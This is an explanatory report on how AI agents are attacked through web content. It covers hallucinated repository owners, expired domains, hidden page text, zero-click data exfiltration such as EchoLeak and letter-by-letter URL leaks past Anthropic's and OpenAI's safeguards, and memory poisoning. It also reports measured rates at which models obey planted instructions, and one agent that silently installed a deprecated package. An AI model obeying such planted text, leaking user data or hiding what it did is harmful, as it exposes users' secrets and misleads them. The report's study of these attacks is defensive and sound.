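In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and Intuit, tested agents using a method they call adversarial HalluSquatting. It starts from a common request, in which a developer asks a coding agent to clone, or download, a software project and gives only the project's name. A GitHub address also includes the name of the account that owns the project, which developers seldom remember. The agent may search for the account name, or the model may guess it.

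An attacker can predict which account a model will wrongly name as a project's owner. They choose a currently popular project, ask several models for it many times, and count how often each invented owner appears. If a common one is unregistered, the attacker opens an account under that name, creates a project with the real project's title, and puts instructions for agents in it. The next agent that guesses the same owner downloads the attacker's project and reads the instructions. The same approach works for agent skills, which users also tend to request by name.

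Spira and colleagues tested six models on ten projects from 2025 and five well-known older ones. The models invented owners for 92% of the recent projects, which were too new to appear much in their training data. The researchers ran the full attack against coding products, using one further project created in September 2024. They also attacked general assistants through invented skills. The table covers the runs in which the attacker aimed to execute code on the user's machine.

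| Product and model | What the user requested | Runs that fetched the attacker's version | Runs in which the attacker's code executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | Project | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Cursor, Sonnet 4.5 | Project | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | Project | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | Project | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | Project | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
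| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | Project | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 Codex | Skill | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenClaw, Opus 4.6 | Skill | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| OpenClaw, Sonnet 4.6 | Skill | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Two other assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, both running Sonnet 4.6, also executed the code in all ten runs. With only 10 or 20 runs each, the differences between products are rough estimates. The coding results also depend on a single project chosen as a case study, and the fetch rate might be near zero for a famous project whose owner every model can identify. Newer models have since replaced most of those in the table, but they will still have little information about a project that became popular last week.

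#### When an invention becomes documentation

An invented name can also end up in a document. Aikido, a security company, found agent skills that referred to an npm package that didn't exist. Whoever wrote the skills had apparently copied a command that a model made up. An Aikido researcher claimed the name and recorded about 74 downloads on the first day and between one and four on each of the next five. Automated copying and scanning of new packages could account for much of the first day's total. The later downloads suggest that a few agents or people were still running the command.

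Models also recall names that were once correct. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes a study by Glow Labs, part of a security company. MCP servers are programs that give agents extra tools, and the study examined sessions in which a coding agent had installed or suggested one that its makers no longer maintained. In 98% of these sessions, the agent seems to have taken the name from its training data. The study included only such sessions, so the 98% doesn't measure how often agents choose unmaintained servers. No stranger had taken over these packages, but they contained security flaws that nobody was going to fix.

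### Whether a benign instruction can be an injection

The company that owned the software wrote the instruction in Clerk's file in good faith, but an agent that followed it could still have run a stranger's program. People disagree about whether that is prompt injection, and the answer affects which defences are worth trying.

One argument for using the term is that both problems have the same cause. Хакер relates the Pandex findings to the difficulty models have separating a user's commands from instructions in outside content. The user asked for a working project, and the specific command came from a file that the agent had retrieved. The file author's good intentions don't reduce the harm to the victim. A definition based on the author's intentions would also oddly exclude attackers who use an instruction that someone else has already published.

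Alon Hertz, one of the Pandex researchers, argues that this problem differs from prompt injection, in a passage that a reader quotes beneath Schneier's post. He says that in a prompt injection someone deliberately plants a malicious instruction, whereas here a real company can write a harmless instruction that becomes dangerous when someone else claims the package or domain it names.

Another reason to keep the two apart is that, in Clerk's case, the model need never read anything the attacker wrote. It reads Clerk's command and passes it to npx, which downloads and runs the attacker's code. Even a stricter model might run the command, because the user had asked it to follow the vendor's documentation. Mondoo's copy of the malware record classifies the package as typosquatting and dependency confusion, two attacks on package registries that don't require an AI agent.

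HalluSquatting is indirect prompt injection, as Spira and colleagues describe it, because the attacker's project contains text written to direct the agent. Clerk's case doesn't fit the usual sense of the term, because nobody planted the instruction. An unregistered domain in a company's documentation could lead to an attack with or without injection. The new owner could publish a page of instructions for agents, which would be an injection against any agent that reads it. If the documentation includes a step to run an installation script from that domain, the owner could supply a malicious script without having to persuade the agent to run it.

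In the first kind of case, the text contains malicious instructions that a filter could detect. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an instruction file found on a computer belonging to a customer of the company Forever Security. The file was disguised as long, dull engineering guidelines, and Codex ran the malware it named in more than 90% of Forever's tests. The model refused a shorter request to install a package, so its resistance to suspicious text had some effect. In Clerk's file, neither a filter nor a more cautious model would have found anything wrong with the wording, and security software on the machine would have detected only a trusted agent installing a package from a trusted registry.

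In that case, the useful check is on the target of the instruction. Checking only whether the package exists is a weak test, because installation fails harmlessly while the name is free, and once an attacker has claimed it, the package exists and passes. This may partly explain why TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* finds that live checks reduce the risk from invented packages but don't eliminate it. A better check would compare the package's publisher with the company whose documentation recommends it, and look at when the package first appeared.

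The agent also has to act on what it learns. In one of Glow Labs' sessions, the agent looked up a package on npm, received a deprecation notice, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user.

Companies can correct their own files without waiting for better agents. Pandex found the 120 faulty sites by extracting domain names from public files and checking whether anyone had registered them. A company could run the same check each time it publishes documentation, and repeat it later in case a name has lapsed. If it finds an unregistered name that its users' agents may already be requesting, it can register the name itself.

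## Hidden text and resources fetched without a click

In the attacks described so far, the model chose each address it opened, whether it found the address in a search result or document or guessed it. The software around a model also sends some requests automatically. For example, a fetch tool follows a redirect, a chat window loads the images in an answer, and a messaging app contacts a website to build a link preview. An attacker can use these requests to insert planted text into the agent's context or extract private data.

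### What sends the request and where the reply goes

Planted text can reach the model only if the reply to a request enters its context. For several automatic requests, it normally doesn't.

| Resource | What sends the request | Whether the reply enters the model's context |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect target | The fetch tool | Yes, as text or a summary |
| Image in an answer | The user's browser or chat app | Normally not; the user sees it |
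| Link preview | The messaging app or its servers | Normally not; the people in the chat see it |
| Linked documentation | The fetch tool, at the model's request | Yes, as text or a summary |
| Page metadata | Nothing extra, since it arrives with the page | Depends on how the fetch tool converts the page |

A redirect lets the owner of one address decide which page the agent reads next. Claude Code's fetch tool limits this by stopping when a redirect leads to a different host. Mintlify's *Web search*, an unofficial guide to Claude Code, adds that the tool asks the user for permission once per host and doesn't need permission for some well-known documentation sites. The agent would therefore follow a redirect from one approved site to another without asking the user.

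Models usually write their answers in Markdown, a simple formatting language in which an image consists of an address and a label. The chat app requests the image from that address when it displays the answer, without the user clicking anything. The model has finished by then and normally never receives the image, but the server has received the request.

When a messaging app previews a link, the app itself contacts the link's server. Willison (2024), a software developer, describes how Slack's automatic preview of a link posted by a chatbot can send data to an attacker. Developers can turn off previews for messages from their Slack apps. PromptArmor, an AI security company, found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through chat apps, is exposed in the same way on Telegram by default.

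The model itself requests linked documentation, and the user rarely chooses the link. In the Pandex test, a single sentence from the user led agents through a vendor's files to a faulty instruction.

Claude Code's search tool returns page titles. Because a page's owner writes its title, a phrase planted there could enter the model's context before the agent opens any page.

### Where planted text sits

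People see a page as a browser draws it, while a model usually receives text that a program has extracted from the page's code. An attacker can hide text from people but not from the program by positioning it far outside the visible area, shrinking it until it is unreadable, or putting it in a code comment, which browsers never display.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns on live websites that hid text in several places. Zscaler sells a security platform that detects such pages. One site posed as documentation for a Python library. Text placed thousands of pixels to the left of the screen told AI agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The site repeated the offer in JSON-LD, a structured data format that helps search engines interpret a page. The other site imitated a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. A hidden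 paragraph told models to treat the site as the official one, and its structured data named the real service's domain as the publisher.

Zscaler suggests that some agents give structured data more weight than ordinary text, but its tests didn't separate the two. The first scam didn't depend entirely on hiding, because the page showed human visitors the same payment options.

Very small or faint text works too. Willison reports that PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding tool, with instructions in one-pixel type on a page presented as an integration guide. Researchers at the browser maker Brave hid text in an image so that people could not make it out, but Perplexity's Comet browser read it from a screenshot and followed it. A filter that examined only the page's code would miss text in an image.

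How much hidden text reaches the model depends on the fetch tool. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, describes tests in which the fetch tool that Anthropic offers to developers seemed to remove style code before the text reached the model. The evidence is fairly weak because it is Claude's own description of what it received. A tool that removes style code but keeps the words also removes the code showing that those words were off-screen. An agent that downloads a page with curl also receives the page's comments and metadata, and would have to work out from the code what a person could see.

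### How an address carries data out

A web address names a server and then an item on that server, and the item's name can be almost any text. Servers commonly log every address requested. If planted text causes a model to add an email's subject line to an address, requesting that address sends the subject line to whoever runs the server. This works even if the server replies with an error, because the attacker needs only the log. HTTPS doesn't prevent this, because it hides the full address from eavesdroppers but not from the server.

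The security researcher Johann Rehberger recalls in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he told OpenAI in early 2023 about a version of this leak that needed no click. He also reported it to Microsoft, which generally stopped Bing Chat from loading images that May. OpenAI added its first protections in December.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a related attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's email and files. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link in invisible characters. The user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

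#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a way to take data from the same assistant without a click. They named the attack EchoLeak. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it from public material and did not reproduce it themselves. It works as follows:

1. The attacker emails an employee. The text reads like an ordinary business request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections doesn't flag it. It also asks for no mention of the email in any answer.
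2. The employee later asks Copilot about something internal, and Copilot retrieves the email along with other material.
3. Following the email, Copilot includes an image in its answer and puts confidential data into the image's address. Microsoft's filter removes ordinary Markdown links, but it misses a variant that gives the address on a separate line.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image. A content security policy, which lists the hosts a page may load things from, would block the attacker's server. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams preview service that the policy permits, and that service requests the attacker's address.

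The employee sees at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published the attack on 11 June, and knew of no attacks on customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

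Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production AI system, but Rehberger had reported similar leaks from ChatGPT and Bing Chat two years earlier. EchoLeak's novelty was the chain of steps that got past three safeguards. Its planted text arrived by email, but text from a web page could leak data the same way.

#### Later leaks

In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, hidden text in an email made the agent search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address that contained what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's machine could have missed it, leaving the user's company with no record of it. The flaw was reported in June and fixed in early August.

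Data leaks through images also continued. In September 2025, Noma Security made Salesforce's agent put the email addresses of sales contacts into the address of an image on an expired domain. Salesforce's content security policy still permitted the domain, which the researchers had registered themselves. In May 2026, Willison described a leak in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. When the user opened such a message, it loaded images whose addresses could contain links for downloading the user's files.

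Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the last is generally the easiest to remove.

### Anthropic's rule for its fetch tool

Anthropic limits how data can leak out by letting the fetch tool open only addresses already in the conversation. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, the Claude chat app was supposed to allow only addresses that the user had typed or the search tool had returned. An earlier version of the developer documentation also listed a limit of 250 characters per address. Even so, Anthropic advised developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that wasn't sensitive.

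The rule's weakness is that it also allows links from fetched pages. Anthropic disclosed this when it launched the tool in September 2025, in a statement quoted in *Claude API* (Willison, 2025).

In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way to exploit this rule. Paul built a website that appeared to require AI visitors to identify their users through an alphabetical directory. Claude could not write the user's name into an address, but it could open the link for the first letter, then a link for the second letter on the next page, and so on. Every address was already on a page that Claude had fetched, so the rule allowed each request, and the sequence of requests spelled out the name.

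Claude had access to personal details because the chat app stores memories of past conversations. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. His site used cloaking to show the trap only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. This also limits ordinary browsing, since Claude can no longer follow a link from one page of a manual to the next.

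Developers who build their own agents don't get this restriction automatically. Anthropic's version of the tool for developers still opens links from fetched pages by default, although a newer setting lets them turn that source off. Code that Claude writes can also get around the rule. If a developer's tool runs the code, it can print an address that Claude composed, and the fetch tool accepts that address by default because it appears in a tool's result. The same setting can exclude such results.

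The developers' tool also refuses addresses that appear to contain a password or access key, unless the developer put the credential in the standing instructions or the user put it in a message. That check wouldn't catch a person's name or employer, and it probably wouldn't catch an access key spelled out one letter at a time, as in Paul's attack.

### OpenAI's check on each address

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a crawler that records addresses on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address it records is unlikely to contain anything private from a user's conversation. ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically only if its exact address is in that record. Otherwise, OpenAI either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and lets them decide.

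OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites insufficient, partly because a trusted site may redirect visitors elsewhere. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) calls the safeguard Safe Url and also describes its use in the Atlas browser and Deep Research. When Safe Url detects that an agent would send a third party information it learned in the conversation, it either shows the user the data and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. OpenAI says most attacks fail before this point because the model refuses, but it gives no rate.

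An earlier restriction in ChatGPT had the same kind of weakness as Anthropic's rule. *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI*, a press report from January 2026, describes an attack that the security company Radware called ZombieAgent. Radware gave the agent ready-made addresses, each ending in one letter or digit, and the agent opened them in an order that spelled out the data. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from opening links in emails unless they appeared in a public index or the user had supplied them.

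The index makes letter-by-letter attacks harder but doesn't prevent them. Rehberger points out that an attacker needs only 36 indexed pages, one for each letter and digit, and that OpenAI acknowledges this method in its technical paper. Leaking a 20-character secret would take 20 visits, or ten if the attacker had 1,296 indexed pages, one for every pair of characters. Rehberger suggests storing each reply for a few minutes, or refusing a second visit to the same address in one session, to make it harder for an attacker to reuse a page for a repeated character.

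Paul's directory would probably fail OpenAI's check, because a crawler is unlikely to have recorded every page that his server could generate. An old page on a lapsed domain might well pass, because a crawler may have recorded its address years ago. The agent could then open the page automatically after a new owner had replaced the text, unless OpenAI removes addresses when a site goes offline. If the domain had a few dozen indexed pages, its buyer could also use them as an alphabet for taking data out. OpenAI acknowledges that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

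### Instructions that send an agent back

Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, and a note can include a web address and an instruction to visit it. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied whether an attacker could use such notes to keep control of an agent. The attack is unrelated to Radware's, despite the similar name.

An agent's memory after session j can be written as M<sub>j+1</sub> = F(M<sub>j</sub>, C<sub>j</sub>), where M<sub>j</sub> is the memory before the session, C<sub>j</sub> is everything that happens in the session, and F is the process that decides what to save. If the agent reads a malicious page during the session, F may save the planted text. In a later session, the text returns to the context as the agent's own memory, even if the user has asked for something unrelated. The attacker only has to publish the page and doesn't need access to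 the memory.

The planted text must also stay in memory, and the researchers adapted it to two common memory designs. A sliding-window memory keeps recent text and discards the oldest, so an ordinary injection soon disappears. The researchers added an instruction to reopen the attacker's page before each action, so that every visit put a new copy into memory. A retrieval memory keeps entries in a database and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the current task. An instruction saved during a shopping task might never be retrieved during a flight booking, so the researchers surrounded it with sentences on many common subjects.

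Yang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash in an agent that could search, open pages and run terminal commands. They first ran tasks that led the agent to the malicious page, using three for the sliding-window agent and 300 for the retrieval agent, whose database had 3,000 entries. They then ran 20 unrelated tasks and counted how often the agent carried out the attacker's command. They averaged three runs and compared the results with those of four ordinary forms of injection.

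In the sliding-window agent, the planted text remained in memory throughout the experiment, while the ordinary injections disappeared. In the retrieval agent, the attack left about 240 copies in the database, compared with about 100 for the ordinary injections. The copies made up less than a tenth of the database, but when the agent recalled 50 entries, about 23 of them were malicious.

The results depended heavily on how the agent stored its memories. An agent that stored past sessions word for word carried out the command in about 77% of later tasks. The rate fell to about 12% when the agent stored written reflections, and to between 3% and 15% when it stored condensed lessons. Three defences that add reminders or markers to the prompt lowered the attack's success rate by only about 10 to 15 percentage points, and it stayed above 60%.

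Yang and colleagues conclude that a single exposure can influence an agent's later behaviour. Their retrieval experiment is weak evidence for that, because it used 300 tasks designed to lead to the malicious page. They also describe a medical assistant and a shopping agent, each infected after one visit, but give no success rates. The revisiting loop is still a serious problem wherever it works, because the attacker can change the page at any time and the agent will collect the new instructions.

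In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make newer models save a false fact about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. They used 700 combinations of a document and a false memory. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases and Kimi K2.6 in up to 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 memories intended to change how an agent acts. When a later session recalled a false memory, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

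An agent may be able to reopen an address from memory, depending partly on where the application puts the agent's memories. Under Anthropic's rules for developers, the fetch tool refuses an address that appears only in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context. By default, it accepts the same address if a memory tool run by the developer returns it. OpenAI's check should stop a request for a new address with the conversation embedded in it, but would allow a return visit to a page in its index.

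A saved address can become dangerous even if no attacker planted it. If an agent saves the address of a documentation page and the page's domain later expires, whoever registers the domain next will receive the agent's visits.

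## Exposure, compliance and harm: what has been measured

The damage from planted instructions depends on how often agents encounter them (the exposure rate), the share of those encounters in which agents obey them (the compliance rate), and the harm that results when they do, such as stolen money or leaked data.

For an agent that makes n searches, the expected loss is

n × e × c × h

where e is the exposure rate, c is the compliance rate, and h is the average loss each time the agent obeys. A high figure for one factor means little if another is close to zero. Most researchers have measured one factor at a time, with different agents and different kinds of malicious material, so multiplying a figure from one study by a figure from another can be badly misleading.

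### Malicious results in ordinary searches

On 23 November 2026, AIR, the company whose lab ran the Web Hole study, published the WebSec Benchmark, a measurement of exposure. AIR's researchers sent 4,719 programming queries to eight search services that developers connect to agents: Firecrawl, Tavily, Perplexity, Parallel, Exa, Nimble, Brave and You.com. According to Faisal, the services returned more than 282,000 results, and 534 searches returned something already known to be malicious. The share of searches that did so ranged from 0.8% to 2.2% across the services.

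These figures are consistent if every service received every query, which makes 8 × 4,719 = 37,752 searches with about 7.5 results each. Dividing 534 by 37,752 gives 1.4%, which is within the published range. The percentages are therefore shares of the searches on one service, or about 38 to 104 of 4,719 searches. Dividing 534 by the number of queries would give 11%, which overstates the risk of a single search eightfold.

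Faisal also reports 1,026 cases in which agents received "malicious or risky" content, about 0.36% of all results. This larger figure is based on a looser standard and seems to be a count of results rather than searches.

AIR sorted its findings into six attack patterns, including prompt injection, pages that imitate a package or its documentation under a slightly misspelt name, and abandoned domains that someone has re-registered and filled with malicious content. Any live examples AIR found of the last pattern would be better evidence of exploitation than the 36 free addresses in its earlier study. But Faisal gives no count for any pattern, so it is unclear how much of the 1.4% involves expired domains, or even text written for agents.

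One of the malicious pages ranked first for queries about cryptocurrency projects and was linked to a code repository called SolanaCry. Its download link had stopped working by the time the researchers looked, so they recovered the malicious program from the Web Archive and connected it to earlier malware campaigns. An agent that opened the page then could not have downloaded the program. Counts of known malicious content can therefore include expired threats. They also miss unidentified attacks, which may be the bigger error, because blacklists missed nearly all the expired domains that malware contacted in the study by Lever and colleagues.

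AIR wrote the benchmark's queries instead of using agents' recorded searches. It started with 8,684 recorded sessions in which open-source coding agents worked on real GitHub issues, selected the 850 with the most searching, and wrote 50 plausible searches for each. That would make 42,500 searches, about nine times the number in the benchmark, and Faisal doesn't explain how AIR reduced them. An agent that searches a lot may be stuck on an unusual problem with few good pages about it, so the exposure rate in an ordinary session could be lower.

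AIR also ranked the services with an index on which higher scores are safer. Firecrawl scored 21.59 and You.com 5.02, a fourfold difference, but the highest exposure rate was less than three times the lowest, so the index must depend on something besides the share of searches with known malicious results. Outsiders can't recalculate it because AIR has not published its queries or its scanner. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) describes AIR's product as a firewall that checks agents' skills, plugins and MCP servers for malicious instructions and other risks, so a high exposure rate would help AIR sell it.

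Faisal mentions that independent researchers have begun to test the same idea with a public method, but gives no results from them. The nearest comparison is from a different security vendor, Netcraft. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* describes a test in which AI search assistants answered questions about how to reach a named brand's online services. About 1.7% of the 2,905 answers contained a malicious link, and 0.28% of the 20,706 links were malicious. Netcraft says the malicious links led to sites that attackers controlled, rather than to invented or parked addresses.

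Netcraft's rates are close to AIR's but don't confirm them. Netcraft asked about customer accounts, which attract fraudsters who imitate login pages, while AIR asked about programming. Tests this different could easily give similar percentages by chance.

Both companies also counted an exposure as soon as a result or link appeared. Claude Code's search tool returns only titles and addresses, so the model would still have to open the page to read any instructions there.

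### How common planted instructions are

Scans of the web measure how many pages contain planted instructions. Google's researchers looked for them in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds 2 to 3 billion pages a month. The scan left out social media, which Google reserved for a separate study. Google says false positives were a serious problem, because many pages that appeared to contain an injection were research papers or articles about injections.

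Google reported a 32% rise in malicious injections but, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, gave no estimate of how common they are. The increase could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers thought that attackers had not yet turned published research into attacks at scale, but expected the attacks to grow in both scale and sophistication.

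Forcepoint's researchers searched public websites for stock phrases, such as ones addressed to any language model reading the page. Help Net Security describes three of the results. One page contained all the details of a PayPal transaction for an agent with access to payments. Another tried to steer agents towards a donation link, and a third seemed to be a test to find out which AI systems would respond. These examples show what attackers attempt but not how common such attempts are, because Forcepoint was hunting for malicious pages rather than sampling the web.

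Khodayari and colleagues measured how common injections are on the web. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches, partly by hand. More than half of the 27,860 matches were harmless text, such as tutorials. The other 12,075 were injections, which appeared on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million.

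Most of these injections were not meant to take over an agent. Site operators had written 81% of them. Khodayari and colleagues added about 3,300 injections from two services that scan internet-connected machines, then classified the whole set by purpose, placing some injections in more than one category. The largest group, 8,469 of 15,387, consisted of instructions to produce garbage such as random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from AI systems, and about 3,100 were meant to expose automated visitors. Destructive or other technical commands appeared in 157, and only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's standing instructions.

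A buyer of an expired domain would also count as the site operator in this classification, so the 81% may include some takeovers. The injections tended to persist. Of the pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, about two-thirds already contained an injection at that time.

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. They searched for English phrases, and a site that used cloaking could have hidden its injection from the archive's crawler. The method would also miss an instruction disguised as ordinary documentation, because it doesn't need to contain any of those phrases.

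| Material examined | Unit | Share with malicious or planted content |
|---|---|---|
| Programming searches on eight services | Searches | 1.4% |
| The same searches | Results | 0.36%, including "risky" content |
| AI answers about brands' online services | Answers | 1.7% |
| The same answers | Links | 0.28% |
| Half of a public web archive | Pages | 0.0008%, including defensive text |

The malicious share of AIR's search results is about 450 times the share of archived pages that contain injections. Part of the gap arises because AIR counted malware and fake package pages as well as injections. Agents also open pages that rank well for a particular question rather than pages at random, and attackers work to make their pages rank highly. Malicious pages could therefore make up a much larger share of what agents read than of the web.

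### How often models obey

To measure compliance, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 of the injections they had collected and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each page to each model in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 runs (1.6%).

The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The researchers attribute the difference to clues in the HTML, which shows when a sentence was in a comment or had been made invisible. In plain text, the sentence looks like any other. Claude Code's fetch tool converts pages to formatted text before a model reads them, which may remove the same clues.

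Small models were the most vulnerable, following the malicious instructions in 8% of plain-text runs. The two closed commercial models followed them in 0.6% of runs across all formats. Some of the rates for HTML are low because a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error. In those runs the page was too long for the model, which produced no summary and so could not follow the instructions. In six of the 5,200 runs, a model flagged the malicious instruction but still followed it.

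These rates apply to models that had no tools and could only write a summary. The researchers warn that a complete agent might be more or less susceptible. The injections were also crude, since 99% of those in the full collection simply told the model to drop its task and do something else.

Agents follow well-disguised instructions far more often. In tests by Spira and colleagues on six coding products, the agent fetched the attacker's project in 72 of 120 runs, and the attacker's code executed in 44. Assuming the code ran only after a fetch, the compliance rate was 61% of the runs in which the agent fetched the project. The developer had asked for a project and the planted instructions appeared to belong to it, so following them looked like part of the task.

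#### Zscaler's tests

In July 2026, Zscaler published tests of 26 models on the two websites it had found. One presented false documentation for a Python library, and the other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. For the first site, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments. It told the agent to help developers with coding problems and to decide for itself which tools to use. The agent had no spending limit, but it ran in an isolated environment with no real money.

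Four of the models Zscaler tested (15%) paid for the fake licence key: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 15% is not a compliance rate, because Zscaler classifies each model only as vulnerable or not and doesn't report the number of attempts. In a single trial, a model that pays on one visit in 20 would usually appear safe. Real developers, however, would probably set a spending limit or require approval for payments.

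For the imitation of DeBank, Zscaler removed the payment tools and asked the models which of several pages they should trust. When the real site's content was among the pages, no model accepted the fake. When the real site was missing but other sources were present, GPT-5.4 called the fake legitimate. When the fake page was the only one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called it legitimate. The figure "two of 26" therefore combines one failure from each of two tests.

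The comparison with the real site is useful, but if that site's own domain has expired and changed hands, the model may have no other official page to check against.

#### Recognising a trap and acting on it

Whether a model says it trusts a page may not predict what an agent will do there. Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials* (2026) describes a test by 1Password, which makes a password manager. The company says every leading model can identify a phishing page when asked. In the test, it gave eight models an inbox, a password vault and routine office tasks in 30 scenarios, each containing a trap. The models retrieved real credentials and entered them into fake login pages.

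Safety scores ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude Opus 4.6, and every model made at least one critical mistake in every run. With a short document of security advice added to the context, the models made far fewer of these mistakes, and several, including all three Claude models tested, made none. 1Password wrote both the advice and the scenarios, so the advice may work less well against traps that 1Password didn't anticipate.

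In many of these traps, the agent reached a fake page with no planted instructions and treated it as genuine, as a person might. A fake documentation site on an expired domain that someone has re-registered would work the same way if it asked for an access key.

#### Newer models and repeated attacks

Most public figures on model safety come from the companies that develop the models. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has begun publishing its own comparison, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, based on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the share of cases in which an attacker succeeded within 15 prompt injection attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate at 2.3%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, had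 the highest at 94.3%.

A page that an agent opens once gives the attacker one attempt, so these figures are higher than the compliance rate for a single exposure. If all 15 attacks were equally strong and independent, the chance of success p for each one would satisfy

1 − (1 − p)<sup>15</sup> = 0.023

which gives p ≈ 0.16%. The same calculation for Nemotron gives about 17%. But an attacker doesn't have to publish an average attack. They can try many versions against a model on their own computer or account and put only the successful one on the page, so the rate within 15 attempts may be a better guide to a patient attacker's chances. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also warns that attackers now use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

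If a company runs a weak open model on its own servers to save money, its agents could therefore comply with malicious instructions many times as often as those of a competitor using the best closed model, even if both search the same web.

#### False answers

An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it instructions, by publishing a false answer for it to repeat. Salesforce, which sells AI agents and a security layer for them, tested this with invented but authoritative-sounding documents. The agents gave the attacker's answer to about 80% of queries in controlled tests. When the planted documents were mixed with more than 100,000 clean ones, the share fell to nearly 25%.

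The lower figure combines exposure and compliance, because the agent had to find the false document before it could accept the claim. If agents accepted the claim 80% of the time once they had found the document, they must have found it in roughly 30% of queries. That is far above the 1.4% in AIR's searches, but Salesforce's researchers wrote their documents to match the queries. Their result shows what an attacker can achieve by targeting a chosen question, whereas AIR measured how often agents encounter existing attacks.

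### Losses and demonstrations

There is little evidence of actual harm. A fake documentation site described by Zscaler offered a payment of about 0.0012 ether, a few dollars in cryptocurrency, as an alternative to paying by card. The attacker's wallet had received payments, but for larger amounts, and Zscaler thinks they may have come from earlier scams. No known payment has been linked to an agent deceived by the page. The only agents known to have paid were Zscaler's own, in its tests, although the company describes those results as "measurable real-world impact".

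| Case | What happened outside a test | What happened only in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Fake licence key | Someone put the site online and promoted it in search results | Four models paid |
| Installation command in Clerk's file | A stranger registered the missing package and could collect details of machines that ran it | No test needed; the number of agents that ran it is unknown |
| Pandex's packages | Programs installed them on company networks | The packages were harmless by design |
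| EchoLeak | Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers | Researchers took data from Copilot |
| File in a Downloads folder | Someone had placed it on a customer's computer | Codex ran the malware in over 90% of Forever Security's tests |

One person has publicly described losing about $2,500 in a similar way. An AI chatbot gave him code that connected to a fake website for Solana, a cryptocurrency network, and he sent the site his private key. He ran the code himself, so the case doesn't involve an agent acting alone, but it shows that a user can lose money when a model passes on a malicious address.

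The shortage of known victims does not show that agents are safe, because a company that loses data may never connect the loss to a web page its agent read weeks earlier. The attacker can change the page afterwards, and the agent may have kept only a summary. Some leaks, such as ShadowLeak, leave no record on the victim's own network.

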